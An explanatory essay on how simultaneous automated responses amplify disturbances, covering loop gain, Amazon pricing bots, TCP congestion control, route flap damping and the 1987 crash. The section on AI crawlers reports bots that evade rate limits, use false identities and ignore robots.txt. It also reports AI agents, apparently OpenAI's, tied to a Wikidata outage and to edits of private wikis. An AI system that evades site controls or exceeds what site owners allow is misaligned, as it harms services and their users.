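# How simultaneous responses by autonomous AI systems can amplify disruption

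## How automated responses damp or amplify a disturbance

A simultaneous automated response occurs when many computer systems, often made by different firms, act on the same information at nearly the same time. This information, called a shared signal, may be a share price, the travel time on a road, the voltage on a power line or an error message from a server. Most such responses are useful and go unnoticed. Drivers leave a blocked road or traders buy what has become cheap, and the disturbance shrinks, which engineers call damping. In other cases the combined action enlarges the disturbance, or creates a new one in the opposite direction, even though every system does what its owner wants.

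Automated systems can act in unison without a common plan or any contact with one another. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes this point about trading systems and automated summary tools that use prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event serves as a public estimate of its probability. Programs that take in the same price may produce similar outputs at about the same time simply because they all observed it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents (systems built on AI models that take actions with little or no human approval of each step) look for the cheapest energy or insurance contract for their users. One supplier lowers its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it. The supplier raises its price to cope with the surge, the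 agents leave together for the next-cheapest supplier, and that supplier raises its price in turn.

Whether a group of systems calms a disturbance or feeds it depends on a few quantities, and simple arithmetic is enough to find them.

### Reinforcement

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the listing over the following days and worked out what the two sellers' pricing programs were doing. Once a day, the program of one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

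Neither rule was strange on its own. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that outside software let Amazon sellers, for example, keep their prices $1 below a rival's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and needed to charge more than profnath because it would then have to buy the book elsewhere.

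The prices rose because the two rules together multiplied them by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in each full round. On the second day of watching, both prices were near $2.8 million after profnath's program moved to about $2,783,000. The bordeebook program then raised its price to $3,536,675.57. Each day's increase was 1.268 times the previous day's. This ratio of each round's change to the previous round's is the loop gain, and when it is above 1, the changes grow. In ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from about $2.2 million on the day of discovery to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

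The same two programs would have driven the price down if the product of their factors had been below 1. If bordeebook had matched profnath's price, its factor would have been 1 and the product 0.9983. The price would then have fallen 0.17% a day until it approached zero or reached a minimum that one of the sellers had set. Bordeebook's actual markup of 27% was far above the 0.17% that would have cancelled profnath's discount and kept the price steady.

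Somebody noticed the prices, and on 19 April profnath's fell to $106.23. bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's. Eisen published the story on 22 April, according to the bookseller Dan Gregory's *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011). Eisen thought the programs lacked a "built-in sanity check" on their own output.

Many disturbances begin differently, with one push from outside that sets off ever smaller reactions. Say that bad news lowers a share price by $1, that automatic selling in response lowers it by another 50 cents, that the selling prompted by those 50 cents takes off 25 cents more, and so on. Here the loop gain is 0.5. With a first move d and a loop gain g, the total is

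d + gd + g²d + g³d + … = d / (1 − g).

The formula follows because multiplying the series by g gives the same series without its first term, d, so the total minus g times the total equals d. It holds only when g is between −1 and 1. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

A loop gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the first move, 0.8 multiplies it by 5, and 0.95 by 20. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses the formula in a model of AI agents that manage investors' portfolios. Kohli simulated the rounds and got 2.00, 5.00 and 19.89. The multiplier grows much faster at high gains. Raising the gain from 0.50 to 0.55 lifts it from 2 to about 2.2, while raising the gain from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts it from 10 to 20. The full effect also takes longer to build up at high gains. At 0.5 the first move is half of the total, but at 0.95 it takes 14 rounds to reach half, so someone who measures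 the damage early will badly underestimate it.

The formula treats the gain as fixed, but it probably varies in real markets. Kohli assumes, in line with a common empirical rule, that the price impact of selling grows with the square root of the unabsorbed orders. Under this assumption, each further sale moves the price less than the one before, so the gain falls as selling mounts and the cascade limits itself. Volatility counteracts this, because the same sale moves prices further when they are already volatile. Nothing similar limited the price of the book on flies, because its two programs multiplied whatever price they found.

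### Overshoot

The Amazon programs pushed in the same direction every day. Systems can also enlarge a disturbance when each of them acts to remove it.

Suppose a road carries 100 vehicles too many and three navigation services detect the excess. Each is built as if it were the only one, so each diverts 100 vehicles. The road loses 300 and ends up 200 short. Each service then sends 200 vehicles back to correct the shortfall, so 600 arrive and the road has 400 too many. The imbalance goes from 100 to −200 to 400, and would next reach −800 if there were enough vehicles.

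To get the general rule, call the imbalance x and let n systems each correct a fraction c of it. Together they remove ncx, which leaves x − ncx, or (1 − nc)x. The loop gain is therefore 1 − nc. With three services that each correct everything, n is 3, c is 1 and the gain is −2: the minus sign means that the imbalance changes sides each round, and the 2 means that it doubles. It dies out only if the gain lies between −1 and 1, which is the same as saying that nc lies between 0 and 2. For three services the possibilities look like this:

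| Share that each service corrects | Loop gain | Imbalance, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5 |
| 2/3 | −1 | 100, −100, 100, −100 |
| 1 | −2 | 100, −200, 400, −800 |

Some overshoot is harmless, as the middle row shows, but the safe value of c depends on n, information a single service may not have. Full correction works for one service alone, since the gain is then zero, so a developer who tests it in isolation will find nothing wrong. With two such services, the system swings back and forth indefinitely, and with three, the swings grow. With ten services, each has to correct less than a fifth of what it detects for the disturbance to die out.

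Economists studied the same problem long before there were navigation apps. In Cournot's model of competition, several firms choose how much of an identical product to make, and the price falls as their total output rises. If the price falls in a straight line, a firm's most profitable reply to a change in its rivals' total output is to change its own output by half as much in the opposite direction. When n firms reply at once and move alike, the loop gain is −(n − 1)/2, or −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. This agrees with the classic results of Palander and Theocharis. As *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarises them, output settles with two firms, oscillates steadily with three, and is unstable with more than three.

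Liu and colleagues then add the condition that no firm's output can be negative. The swings can no longer grow without limit, and the firms either settle or end up alternating between two states. They prove that cycles of more than two states are impossible. Similar physical limits would keep the number of vehicles on the road from reaching −800, but stopping the growth does not restore the balance. If the firms instead adjust one after another, so that each sees the result of the previous move, they reach the equilibrium however many firms there are. Each firm makes the best reply to the output it observes, so the instability comes from replying at the same time, not from crude programming.

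A larger population can also raise the gain by making the group's response less random. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models individuals who react, with some randomness, to a mismatch between current conditions and what they want, and combines their reactions by something close to a majority vote. One person responds weakly and erratically to a slight mismatch, but a majority among thousands almost certainly responds because the random errors cancel. This cancellation lets large groups judge more accurately than their members, and it also makes the group's reaction steeper. Beyond a critical population, the modeled group swings between two states.

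### Delay and speed

The condition that nc must stay below 2 assumes that every system acts on the current imbalance. Travel times and inventory counts are often out of date, and systems that rely on them keep making corrections after the need has passed. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, cites the exact limit for delayed information, which earlier mathematicians had proved. If the information is k rounds old, the imbalance dies out only when nc lies between 0 and 2 cos(kπ/(2k + 1)). The upper limit is 2 with current information, 1 with a delay of one round, and about 0.62 with a delay of two rounds.

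If each of the three navigation services corrects half of the excess, nc is 1.5, and with fresh information the imbalance shrinks from 100 to −50 to 25. If each service instead uses the previous round's figure, and the excess had already stood at 100 for a round, the sequence becomes 100, −50, −200, −125, 175, 362.5. The imbalance now grows, even though the services react as strongly as before. With that one-round delay, each service would have to correct less than a third of the excess for the system to be stable.

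Faster responses shorten each round without changing the loop gain. At one round a day, the Amazon programs would have needed about 51 days to raise the book's price from $134.97 to its peak, which gave several people time to notice. At one round a second, they would have needed less than a minute. *Price as Focal Point* predicts that AI systems will compress feedback in this way because they spread signals faster and respond to them more similarly. According to Reid and colleagues, the dynamics are familiar from bank runs and market crashes, but AI agents could produce them at this speed and scale outside high-frequency trading.

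They propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to damp the loop and give people and other systems more time to react. Whether this stabilizes the system depends on where the delay falls. If agents keep making decisions while their earlier orders wait, each decision is based on information that omits those orders, and by the condition above the group can then tolerate less correction than before. A longer gap between rounds of decisions, with fresh information at the start of each round, avoids this problem. *The Phases of Hierarchy* proposes less frequent elections for a similar reason, so that institutions can settle before the next burst of public reaction.

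### Correlation

So far every system has responded identically. Real systems differ, and partial differences help less than one might expect.

If 1,000 systems each have an even chance of drawing on a shared resource, on average 500 will draw on it. If their choices are independent, the total typically differs from 500 by about 16 (one standard deviation), so a resource with room for 550 will almost never run out. If the choices instead have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same, the average is still 500, but the typical deviation rises to about 274 and the spare capacity of 50 offers hardly any protection.

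*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) derives the general result. The variance of a total, which is the square of its standard deviation, adds up the variation of every system and the shared variation of every pair. N systems have N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the pairs soon dominate. If r is the correlation between any two systems, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be for independent ones. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective number:

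N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The effective number of systems is the number of fully independent systems whose average would vary as much as the average of the whole group. For 1,000 systems with a correlation r of 0.3, it is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3. Even a million systems with the same correlation would have an effective number of about 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.33 here. Cutting the correlation to 0.03 would raise the effective number for the original 1,000 systems to about 32.

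The paper uses this result to explain an experiment in which AI agents with similar reasoning overloaded a shared resource more often than agents choosing independently at random. This explanation is only partly convincing. The derivation sets average demand equal to capacity, so demand will exceed capacity roughly half the time whether or not the choices are correlated. Correlation does greatly increase the size of any excess.

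In Kohli's account, correlation sets the size of the initial push, and loop gain determines how much that push is then amplified or damped. Loop gain can be dangerous even when many systems act independently, while identical systems are harmless if their actions never feed back into the signal and the resource has room for them all.

### Interaction effects and common faults

Many systems can fail together because they react to one another, which is an interaction effect, or because they share a defect, which is a common fault. An interaction effect is an outcome that none of the systems would have produced alone. An example of a common fault is a faulty software update that crashes every machine it is installed on, even if the machines are not connected to each other.

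A useful test is to imagine one of the systems running alone. The machine with the faulty update would still crash. Bordeebook's program would have changed its price once and stopped if its rival's price had stayed fixed. A lone navigation service would have cleared the road in one round.

Common faults and feedback often occur together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, combines them in one equation. The harm an AI agent does is the sum of a common shock, its own private error, and a share λ of the average harm among its peers. Averaged over the group, the shock and the private errors are multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), the same multiplier as before with λ in place of the loop gain. If λ is zero, agents that share a defective component still fail together, but only because of the common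 fault. If λ is 0.5, the same defect does twice as much harm.

Without a common shock, the private errors in a large group of agents that influence one another average out before the multiplier acts on them. The average level of harm is higher than it would be if the agents ignored each other, but it is steady, and no sudden collective failure follows. This weakens some of the case for alarm about such agents. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that anyone who considers interaction a systemic risk has to explain what it is amplifying.

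The paper suggests that agents might rely on each other more heavily in a crisis than in quiet times. If private errors average one unit of harm, and λ, the strength of this reliance, rises from 0.2 on calm days to 0.8 on bad ones, average harm rises from 1.25 units to 5. The increase affects the whole group at once even though the agents share no model, tool or data source, so running each agent on a different AI model would not prevent it. The mathematics is sound, but the premise is a conjecture because, according to the paper, no experiment has yet tested whether λ rises under stress.

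Group-level figures cannot show which mechanism was at work, since a hidden common defect, a chain of failures and mutual imitation can all produce the same joint movement. Nagaraj and Lee think separating them takes deliberate variation, such as changing which agents can contact which and comparing the results. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Using several suppliers limits how far one supplier's defect can reach, but it does not stop agents from reacting to each other. For that problem, the paper suggests weaker reactions under stress, or dividing the agents into groups that face separate conditions. Such separation is hard to achieve in a financial market, where serious disorder tends to reach every group at once.

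## Network congestion and the rules that contained it, 1986–2026

In October 1986, data traffic between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California campus 400 yards away slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. This was the first in a series of "congestion collapses" on the early internet. Jacobson investigated with Mike Karels of Berkeley, and *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the software computers used to resend lost data.

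### How the collapse fed itself

Computers send data in small units called packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If a timer runs out before the acknowledgment comes back, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. This works well when traffic is light.

When several computers together send more than a link can carry, packets queue at the router, the machine that forwards them, and acknowledgments take longer to return. Timers run out for packets that are still in the queue, so the senders transmit duplicates. These lengthen the queue, which makes more timers run out. Jacobson compares this resending to "pouring gasoline on a fire". Once the queue is full, the router discards packets, and the senders must resend those too. The link stays busy, but much of what it carries is useless copies.

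The timers used at the time made this likely. The suggested setting was twice the average round-trip time, which Jacobson calculated was suitable for a network running at up to 30% of capacity. Round trips become longer and more variable as a network fills up. At 75% of capacity, the load on the Arpanet research network during a later collapse, round-trip times should be expected to vary by a factor of 16.

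Jacobson describes the queue with a simple equation. The load L in each interval is the new traffic N plus a fraction γ of the previous load, which covers leftover packets and the resending they cause:

L(now) = N + γ L(before).

Here γ is the loop gain. If γ is below 1, the load settles at N/(1 − γ), the same formula as for automatic selling. If γ is 1 or more, the load grows until the router runs out of room.

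Part of the problem was a defect in the software that many computers used to send data. In one of Jacobson's traces, a single transfer used only 35% of the bandwidth available to it. Its sender began with a large burst that overflowed the queue, then resent almost everything at least once and one stretch of data five times. Congestion made each computer's resending more harmful to the others.

### Slow increases and sharp cuts

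Jacobson's remedy was based on the principle that a connection already running at full rate should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgments supply the timing, since they return no faster than the slowest link delivers packets. The new software also accounted for variation in round-trip times when setting its timers, and waited exponentially longer after each failed attempt to send the same packet. A new connection began with one packet in transit and doubled the number every round trip, instead of starting with a burst.

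The main change was in how a sender searched for the right speed. As long as no packets were lost, it raised the number it allowed in transit by about one per round trip. After a loss, it dropped this limit to one packet, raised it quickly to half its former value, and then resumed the slow increase. Engineers call this combination of steady growth and halving additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets on most routes, so a loss almost always meant a full queue, and the sender needed no message from the network telling it to slow down.

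Senders raise their speed more gently than they cut it because a network is easy to overfill and slow to recover. Jacobson warns that if senders raised their speed by a percentage, as they cut it, they would repeatedly overshoot and the traffic would oscillate wildly.

To test the rule, Jacobson had four computers at the laboratory each send a megabyte to a partner computer on campus over one shared link. Without the rule, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted, and one transfer ran at a sixteenth of the speed of the fastest. With the rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the link ran at full capacity. The test was small, and Jacobson chose conditions that would provoke congestion, though they were not far from everyday use.

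Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase/Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks*, showed why such a rule should also divide a link fairly. Take two senders, A at 10 units and B at 50, on a link that carries 60. When the link overflows, both halve their speed, and then both rise by equal amounts until it is full again:

| Step | A | B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
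| Link full | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Both halve | 5 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Both add 15 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Both halve | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Both add 15 | 25 | 35 | 60 | 10 |

When the senders halve their speeds, the gap between them also halves. Equal increases leave the gap unchanged, so it shrinks from 40 to 20 to 10 and keeps shrinking. If the senders doubled their speeds after each cut instead of adding equal amounts, they would return to 10 and 50, and B would always have five times A's share. Chiu and Jain found that the additive rule leads to efficient and fair sharing from any starting point.

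The rule also avoids a problem that the three navigation services faced, where the safe level of correction depended on how many services there were. If every sender halves its own traffic, the total halves, however many senders there are. The number still matters when senders increase their traffic. If two thousand senders each add one packet per round trip, they add two thousand packets in total, so a link shared by many senders overflows more often.

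Chiu and Jain's argument assumes that all senders get the same signal at the same time. *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002) calls this a well-known unrealistic assumption. If only A had lost a packet in the first round, the speeds would have been 5 and 50, and the gap would have grown. Jacobson's own test shows a lasting inequality of this kind. Two of the four senders were paired with older receivers that acknowledged packets in batches, which made the senders transmit in bursts. Those two senders lost packets about three times as often as the other two and ended up with 4.5 kilobytes per second, compared with 8 for the others.

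Later designs used rising delay, rather than packet loss, as the sign of congestion. Delay gives an earlier warning because it rises before a queue fills and packets are lost. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, a 1994 design called TCP Vegas took this approach, and several systems have followed it, including Google's BBR.

### Timers that drift into step

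Congestion can also come from machines that do not respond to load. Routers regularly send each other updates about which routes are working. In 1988, researchers at the Berkeley laboratory found that the routers on their local network, which sent updates every 120 seconds, were all sending them at the same moment within hours of a restart. Network designers had assumed that the updates would be spread evenly over time if each router ran its own timer.

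Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, explain how routers come to send their updates at the same time. In their model, a router restarts its timer only after it has prepared its own update and processed any that arrived meanwhile. If each of these tasks takes 0.11 seconds and router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after router A's, both routers have two updates to handle. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began, and they restart their timers together. Each router added to such a cluster gives the others more work to finish before restarting their timers, so the cluster's cycle becomes longer than that of a router on its own. Its updates therefore drift later until they overlap with those of other routers, which then join the cluster.

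Small random variations in timing can break up a cluster, depending on the number of routers. Floyd and Jacobson found a sharp threshold. Routers lose synchronization below it, even if something like a power failure has synchronized them, and above it they become synchronized however they started. Adding a single router can therefore synchronize the whole network, and there may be no gradual warning.

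One solution is to add a random amount to each waiting time, but the amount has to be large. Routers on the internal network of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto needed about 300 milliseconds to process an update, and Floyd and Jacobson calculated that the routers would have had to add at least a second of randomness. Another solution is a timer that keeps running while the router processes updates.

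The evidence that synchronized routing updates harmed the internet is indirect. In May 1992, at least 3% of test packets from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT disappeared, with losses recurring every 90 seconds. Routers in New England caused the losses by not forwarding traffic while they processed large updates, but nobody could show that the updates were synchronized. The harm is clearer when clients are waiting for a server. In an early version of Sprite, an experimental operating system, many computers became synchronized while waiting for a failed file server, and their simultaneous attempts to reconnect considerably delayed the recovery. Cloud services have since had similar retry storms.

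Jacobson's congestion rule can synchronize senders. Those that share a full queue may lose packets at the same time, then halve their sending rates and increase them again in step. To prevent this, Floyd and Jacobson proposed that the router choose at random which packets to drop.

### A stabilizing rule that delayed recovery

In the mid-1990s, network operators adopted route flap damping, a rule against unstable routes. The networks that make up the internet send their neighbors messages listing the blocks of addresses they can reach, and a line that keeps failing and recovering can set off a stream of these messages around the world. Under the rule, a router added penalty points to a route each time the route changed. Cisco routers added 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of path, and the penalty halved every 15 minutes. Once the penalty passed 2,000, the router ignored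 the route until the penalty had dropped to 750. Operators widely credited the rule with keeping the internet stable.

Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, showed that damping could also cut off a route that had failed only once, for up to an hour. One of their examples has five networks, all connected to each other, and an outside network, X, connected only to network 5. Network 1 withdraws the route to a destination. Network 5 still has paths its neighbors offered earlier, so it switches to the one through network 2. That path also ends at network 1 and is dead, but network 5 has not yet been notified. It announces this path to X, then two longer dead paths, and finally a withdrawal.

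X has now counted three path changes and one withdrawal, for a penalty of just under 2,500. When network 1 restores the route soon after, X ignores it and has no connection for at least another 15 minutes. If network 5 had lacked alternative paths, X would have counted 1,000 points and accepted the restored route at once. Every router followed its instructions, so this is an interaction effect. X treated the search for a detour as a sign of an unstable line. Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect with four real routers from Cisco and its competitor Juniper. In records of real internet routing, they found frequent route changes of the kind that can cause such long delays. But they acknowledged that nobody had rigorously studied how widely operators used damping or how much it affected the internet's stability.

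Many operators then turned damping off. RIPE, which represents network operators in Europe, advised against using it because common settings could do more harm than good. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) proposed using it again with higher thresholds. In a week of measurements at one router in 2010, 3% of address blocks accounted for 36% of update messages, but the old threshold of 2,000 suppressed 13% of blocks, which cut messages by 47%. A threshold of 6,000 suppressed only 1.3% of blocks and cut messages by 19%, while 12,000 suppressed 0.2% and cut messages by 11%. Pelsser and colleagues recommend at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggest a test mode that calculates which routes the rule would suppress without suppressing them, which could have revealed the problem in the 1990s.

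### AI crawlers and agents

Websites now face heavy automated traffic without a common rule to limit it. Companies that train AI models use crawlers, programs that copy web pages and files in bulk. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the foundation that runs Wikipedia needed 50% more bandwidth for its images and videos in the spring of 2025 than in January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

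The difference comes from how Wikimedia stores its pages. Human readers tend to look up the same topics, so regional data centers keep copies of popular pages. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests go to a central data center. This constant load leaves less capacity for sudden surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate, network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say a surge of this size should not have caused problems. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open source projects are struggling with crawlers too.

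Wikimedia may be partly to blame. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, replied to Mueller and colleagues that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even considerate developers had to fetch them one by one. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape content that is available in bulk, probably because companies prefer one tool that works on every site.

In May 2026, scrapers caused a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a public database of facts. The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), records that scrapers overloaded the service at one data center on 7 May and many users' queries timed out. An automatic limit on requests then took effect, but it also blocked the program that kept the service's data up to date. The data fell behind, which triggered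 another safeguard that restricted requests to the main Wikidata site. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), half of outside queries timed out, and six servers were giving out data more than 20 hours old.

On 8 May, the engineers imposed strict limits on the scrapers they had found, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had missed one scraper because they had searched only a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. Timeouts returned to normal only after the engineers found that scraper in the service's own logs on 11 May and blocked it.

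In October, Wikimedia said that AI agents run by OpenAI might have contributed to the outage. Dunya News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents 'tied to data service disruption'* (2026) reports that the agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyze the activity, so the agents' share of the load is still uncertain. The scrapers seem to have simply overloaded the service, since their requests would have used up the same capacity even if none of them had reacted to anything. The interaction was between Wikimedia's own safeguards, one of which set off the other.

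Crawlers can react to being blocked. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that some evade rate limits, use false identities, and ignore robots.txt, the file where a site lists pages crawlers should not visit. Wikimedia's countermeasures can then affect everyone who reuses its content. This could become a loop of evasion and ever broader blocking, but Wikimedia's figures measure load, not how crawlers respond to blocks, so the strength of this feedback is unknown.

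Jacobson's remedy worked because senders shared a rule, could apply it using only what they observed themselves, and nearly all followed it. AI crawlers and agents would have the information needed to apply a similar rule, since slow responses, timeouts and "too many requests" errors indicate an overloaded site much as a lost packet indicates a full queue. Their connections generally follow network congestion rules already, because standard networking software includes them. But those rules protect network links, and the bottleneck in May was a database. A short query uses almost no link capacity but can keep a database busy for a long time.

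Requests to websites have no equivalent of Jacobson's halving rule. Wikimedia's bot policy asks each bot to use at most two connections and 25 megabits per second when downloading media files. Unlike Jacobson's rule, this fixed limit does not adjust to the number of users, so 40 bots at the limit use one gigabit per second and 400 use ten.

Compliance is the largest gap. The 1988 rule reached many computers through Berkeley Unix, and it came with improvements that directly benefited their owners. The gentler start alone more than doubled the useful speed of one transfer in Jacobson's tests. A crawler's operator gains nothing comparable by slowing down, and may lose out to operators who don't. Suppose A and B each send 30 units over the link of 60, and B stops halving its rate. At the next overflow, A drops to 15 while B stays at 30. Both then rise by 7.5, which fills the link again with A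 at 22.5 and B at 37.5. A loses a quarter of its share each cycle and is down to 12.7 after three.

Jacobson expected routers to drop most of the packets from senders like B. A website can do something similar only if it can tell its visitors apart, which false identities prevent. In TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*, Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's head of product and technology, asks that AI companies at least make their systems easy for site owners to recognize, so that owners can decide how those systems use their services.

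## Automatic selling before high-speed trading, 1987–2007

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. Much of the selling came from institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of following a computer model's instructions to sell shares when their price falls. Such sales can lower the price further and lead to more selling, much as resent packets lengthened the queues that had delayed the originals during the first congestion collapse at Berkeley in 1986.

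### A formula that sells as prices fall

Portfolio insurance lets an investor share in a rising market while limiting the loss in a falling one. In a simple version, a fund worth 100 sets a minimum value of 80, called the floor. The 20 above the floor is its cushion. With a multiplier of 3, the fund keeps three times the cushion, or 60, in shares and the other 40 in cash.

Now share prices fall by 10%. The shares are worth 54, the whole fund 94 and the cushion 14. The fund can now hold only 3 × 14 = 42 in shares, so it sells 12. In Kohli's general formula, a fund with a multiplier m and an amount e in shares sells (m − 1)e times the percentage fall, which here is 2 × 60 × 10% = 12. With a multiplier of 1, the fund would never trade, because the price fall alone would reduce its shareholding to the target.

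The insurance costs the fund money when prices fall and then recover. If prices climb back to where they started, the remaining shares are worth 46.67 and the fund 98.67, which is 1.33 less than before the fall. The rule then has the fund buy back 9.33 of shares at a higher price than it sold them for. The floor also holds only if the fund can trade as prices fall. A sudden drop of more than a third would use up the cushion before the fund could sell anything. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, names low trading costs and continuous prices as preconditions of all such programs, and the crash undermined both. Most programs still met their guaranteed minimum, but many did worse than expected.

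The programs of 1987 generally used a more complicated rule than the multiplier rule, which uses only the fund's value and its floor. Their rule imitated a put option, the right to sell shares at a fixed price on a later date. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, traces the idea to the option-pricing theory that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. The theory implies that an investor can reproduce an option by shifting money between shares and cash. The right amount of shares depends on their price, the time left and expected volatility, so a fund may have to trade even when prices don't change.

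Both rules call for selling in a falling market, and in similar amounts. The fund in the example sold a fifth of its original shareholding after a 10% fall, and the typical model in 1987 called for sales of more than 20%, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). President Reagan appointed the task force, chaired by Nicholas Brady, to investigate the crash.

Most insurers sold index futures instead of the shares themselves, because this was faster and cheaper. Index futures are contracts whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500. The Task Force found that insurers had come to regard the futures market as "a separate haven of liquidity", where they could sell huge positions quickly with little effect on the price. That belief would have been reasonable for one fund acting alone. But the assets under such programs more than quadrupled during 1987, to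 between $60 billion and $90 billion. Pension funds that bought the insurance also typically moved more of their money into shares because they felt protected.

### Black Monday

The decline began on Wednesday, 14 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal in Congress to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. At the low estimate of $60 billion, the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the formulas and could see that the insurers were behind, so they had a reason to sell first and buy back later at a lower price.

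In the first half hour of trading on Monday, a few insurers sold nearly $400 million of futures. Their selling reached the New York Stock Exchange through index arbitrage. When futures are cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares to profit from the difference, which pulls share prices down too. Some insurers also began to sell shares directly, and one sent 13 orders of almost $100 million each. Financial History (2018) identifies this seller as Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, which was selling from General Motors' $33 billion portfolio.

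Selling pressure was heaviest between 11:40 and 2 o'clock, when portfolio insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. Delays in the exchange's electronic order system then made arbitrage unreliable, and many arbitrageurs withdrew. Their withdrawal removed some sellers of shares but also important buyers of futures. Futures prices dropped far below share prices, and potential buyers of shares took the gap as a sign that shares would fall further. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738.

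The selling was concentrated in a few firms. Three insurers accounted for just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares sold in New York that day. In futures, insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion, of which three firms sold $2.8 billion. The $4 billion was more than 40% of the volume, excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. The Task Force calculated that these sales were still a small fraction of what the formulas required. Some other large sellers used no such formula, including a few mutual funds that sold $900 million of shares, largely to pay customers who wanted their money back.

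At 12:15 the next day, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading for 50 minutes, which cut most of the insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is good evidence that their selling mattered, but it cannot show how much, because the suspension also removed the alarming futures price and the cheaper alternative to buying shares, and companies were announcing plans to buy back their own stock.

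### How buyers can mistake a formula for bad news

Only 3% of all publicly traded US shares changed hands during the crash, yet the market lost about $1 trillion in value. If investors have a firm idea of what shares are worth, a modest volume of forced selling should attract buyers long before prices fall by a quarter. Gennotte and Leland (1990) offer an explanation in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. Hayne Leland helped invent portfolio insurance, so he was hardly neutral, but the paper's argument does not excuse portfolio insurance.

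In their model, investors learn from prices. An investor who sees a share fall does not know whether the sellers have bad news about the company or are following a formula. If she suspects bad news, she lowers her estimate of what the share is worth and has less reason to buy it at the lower price. The market is therefore much less able to absorb sales than traditional models suggest, and prices can drop abruptly from one level to another even if few investors use formulas and nobody panics or behaves irrationally.

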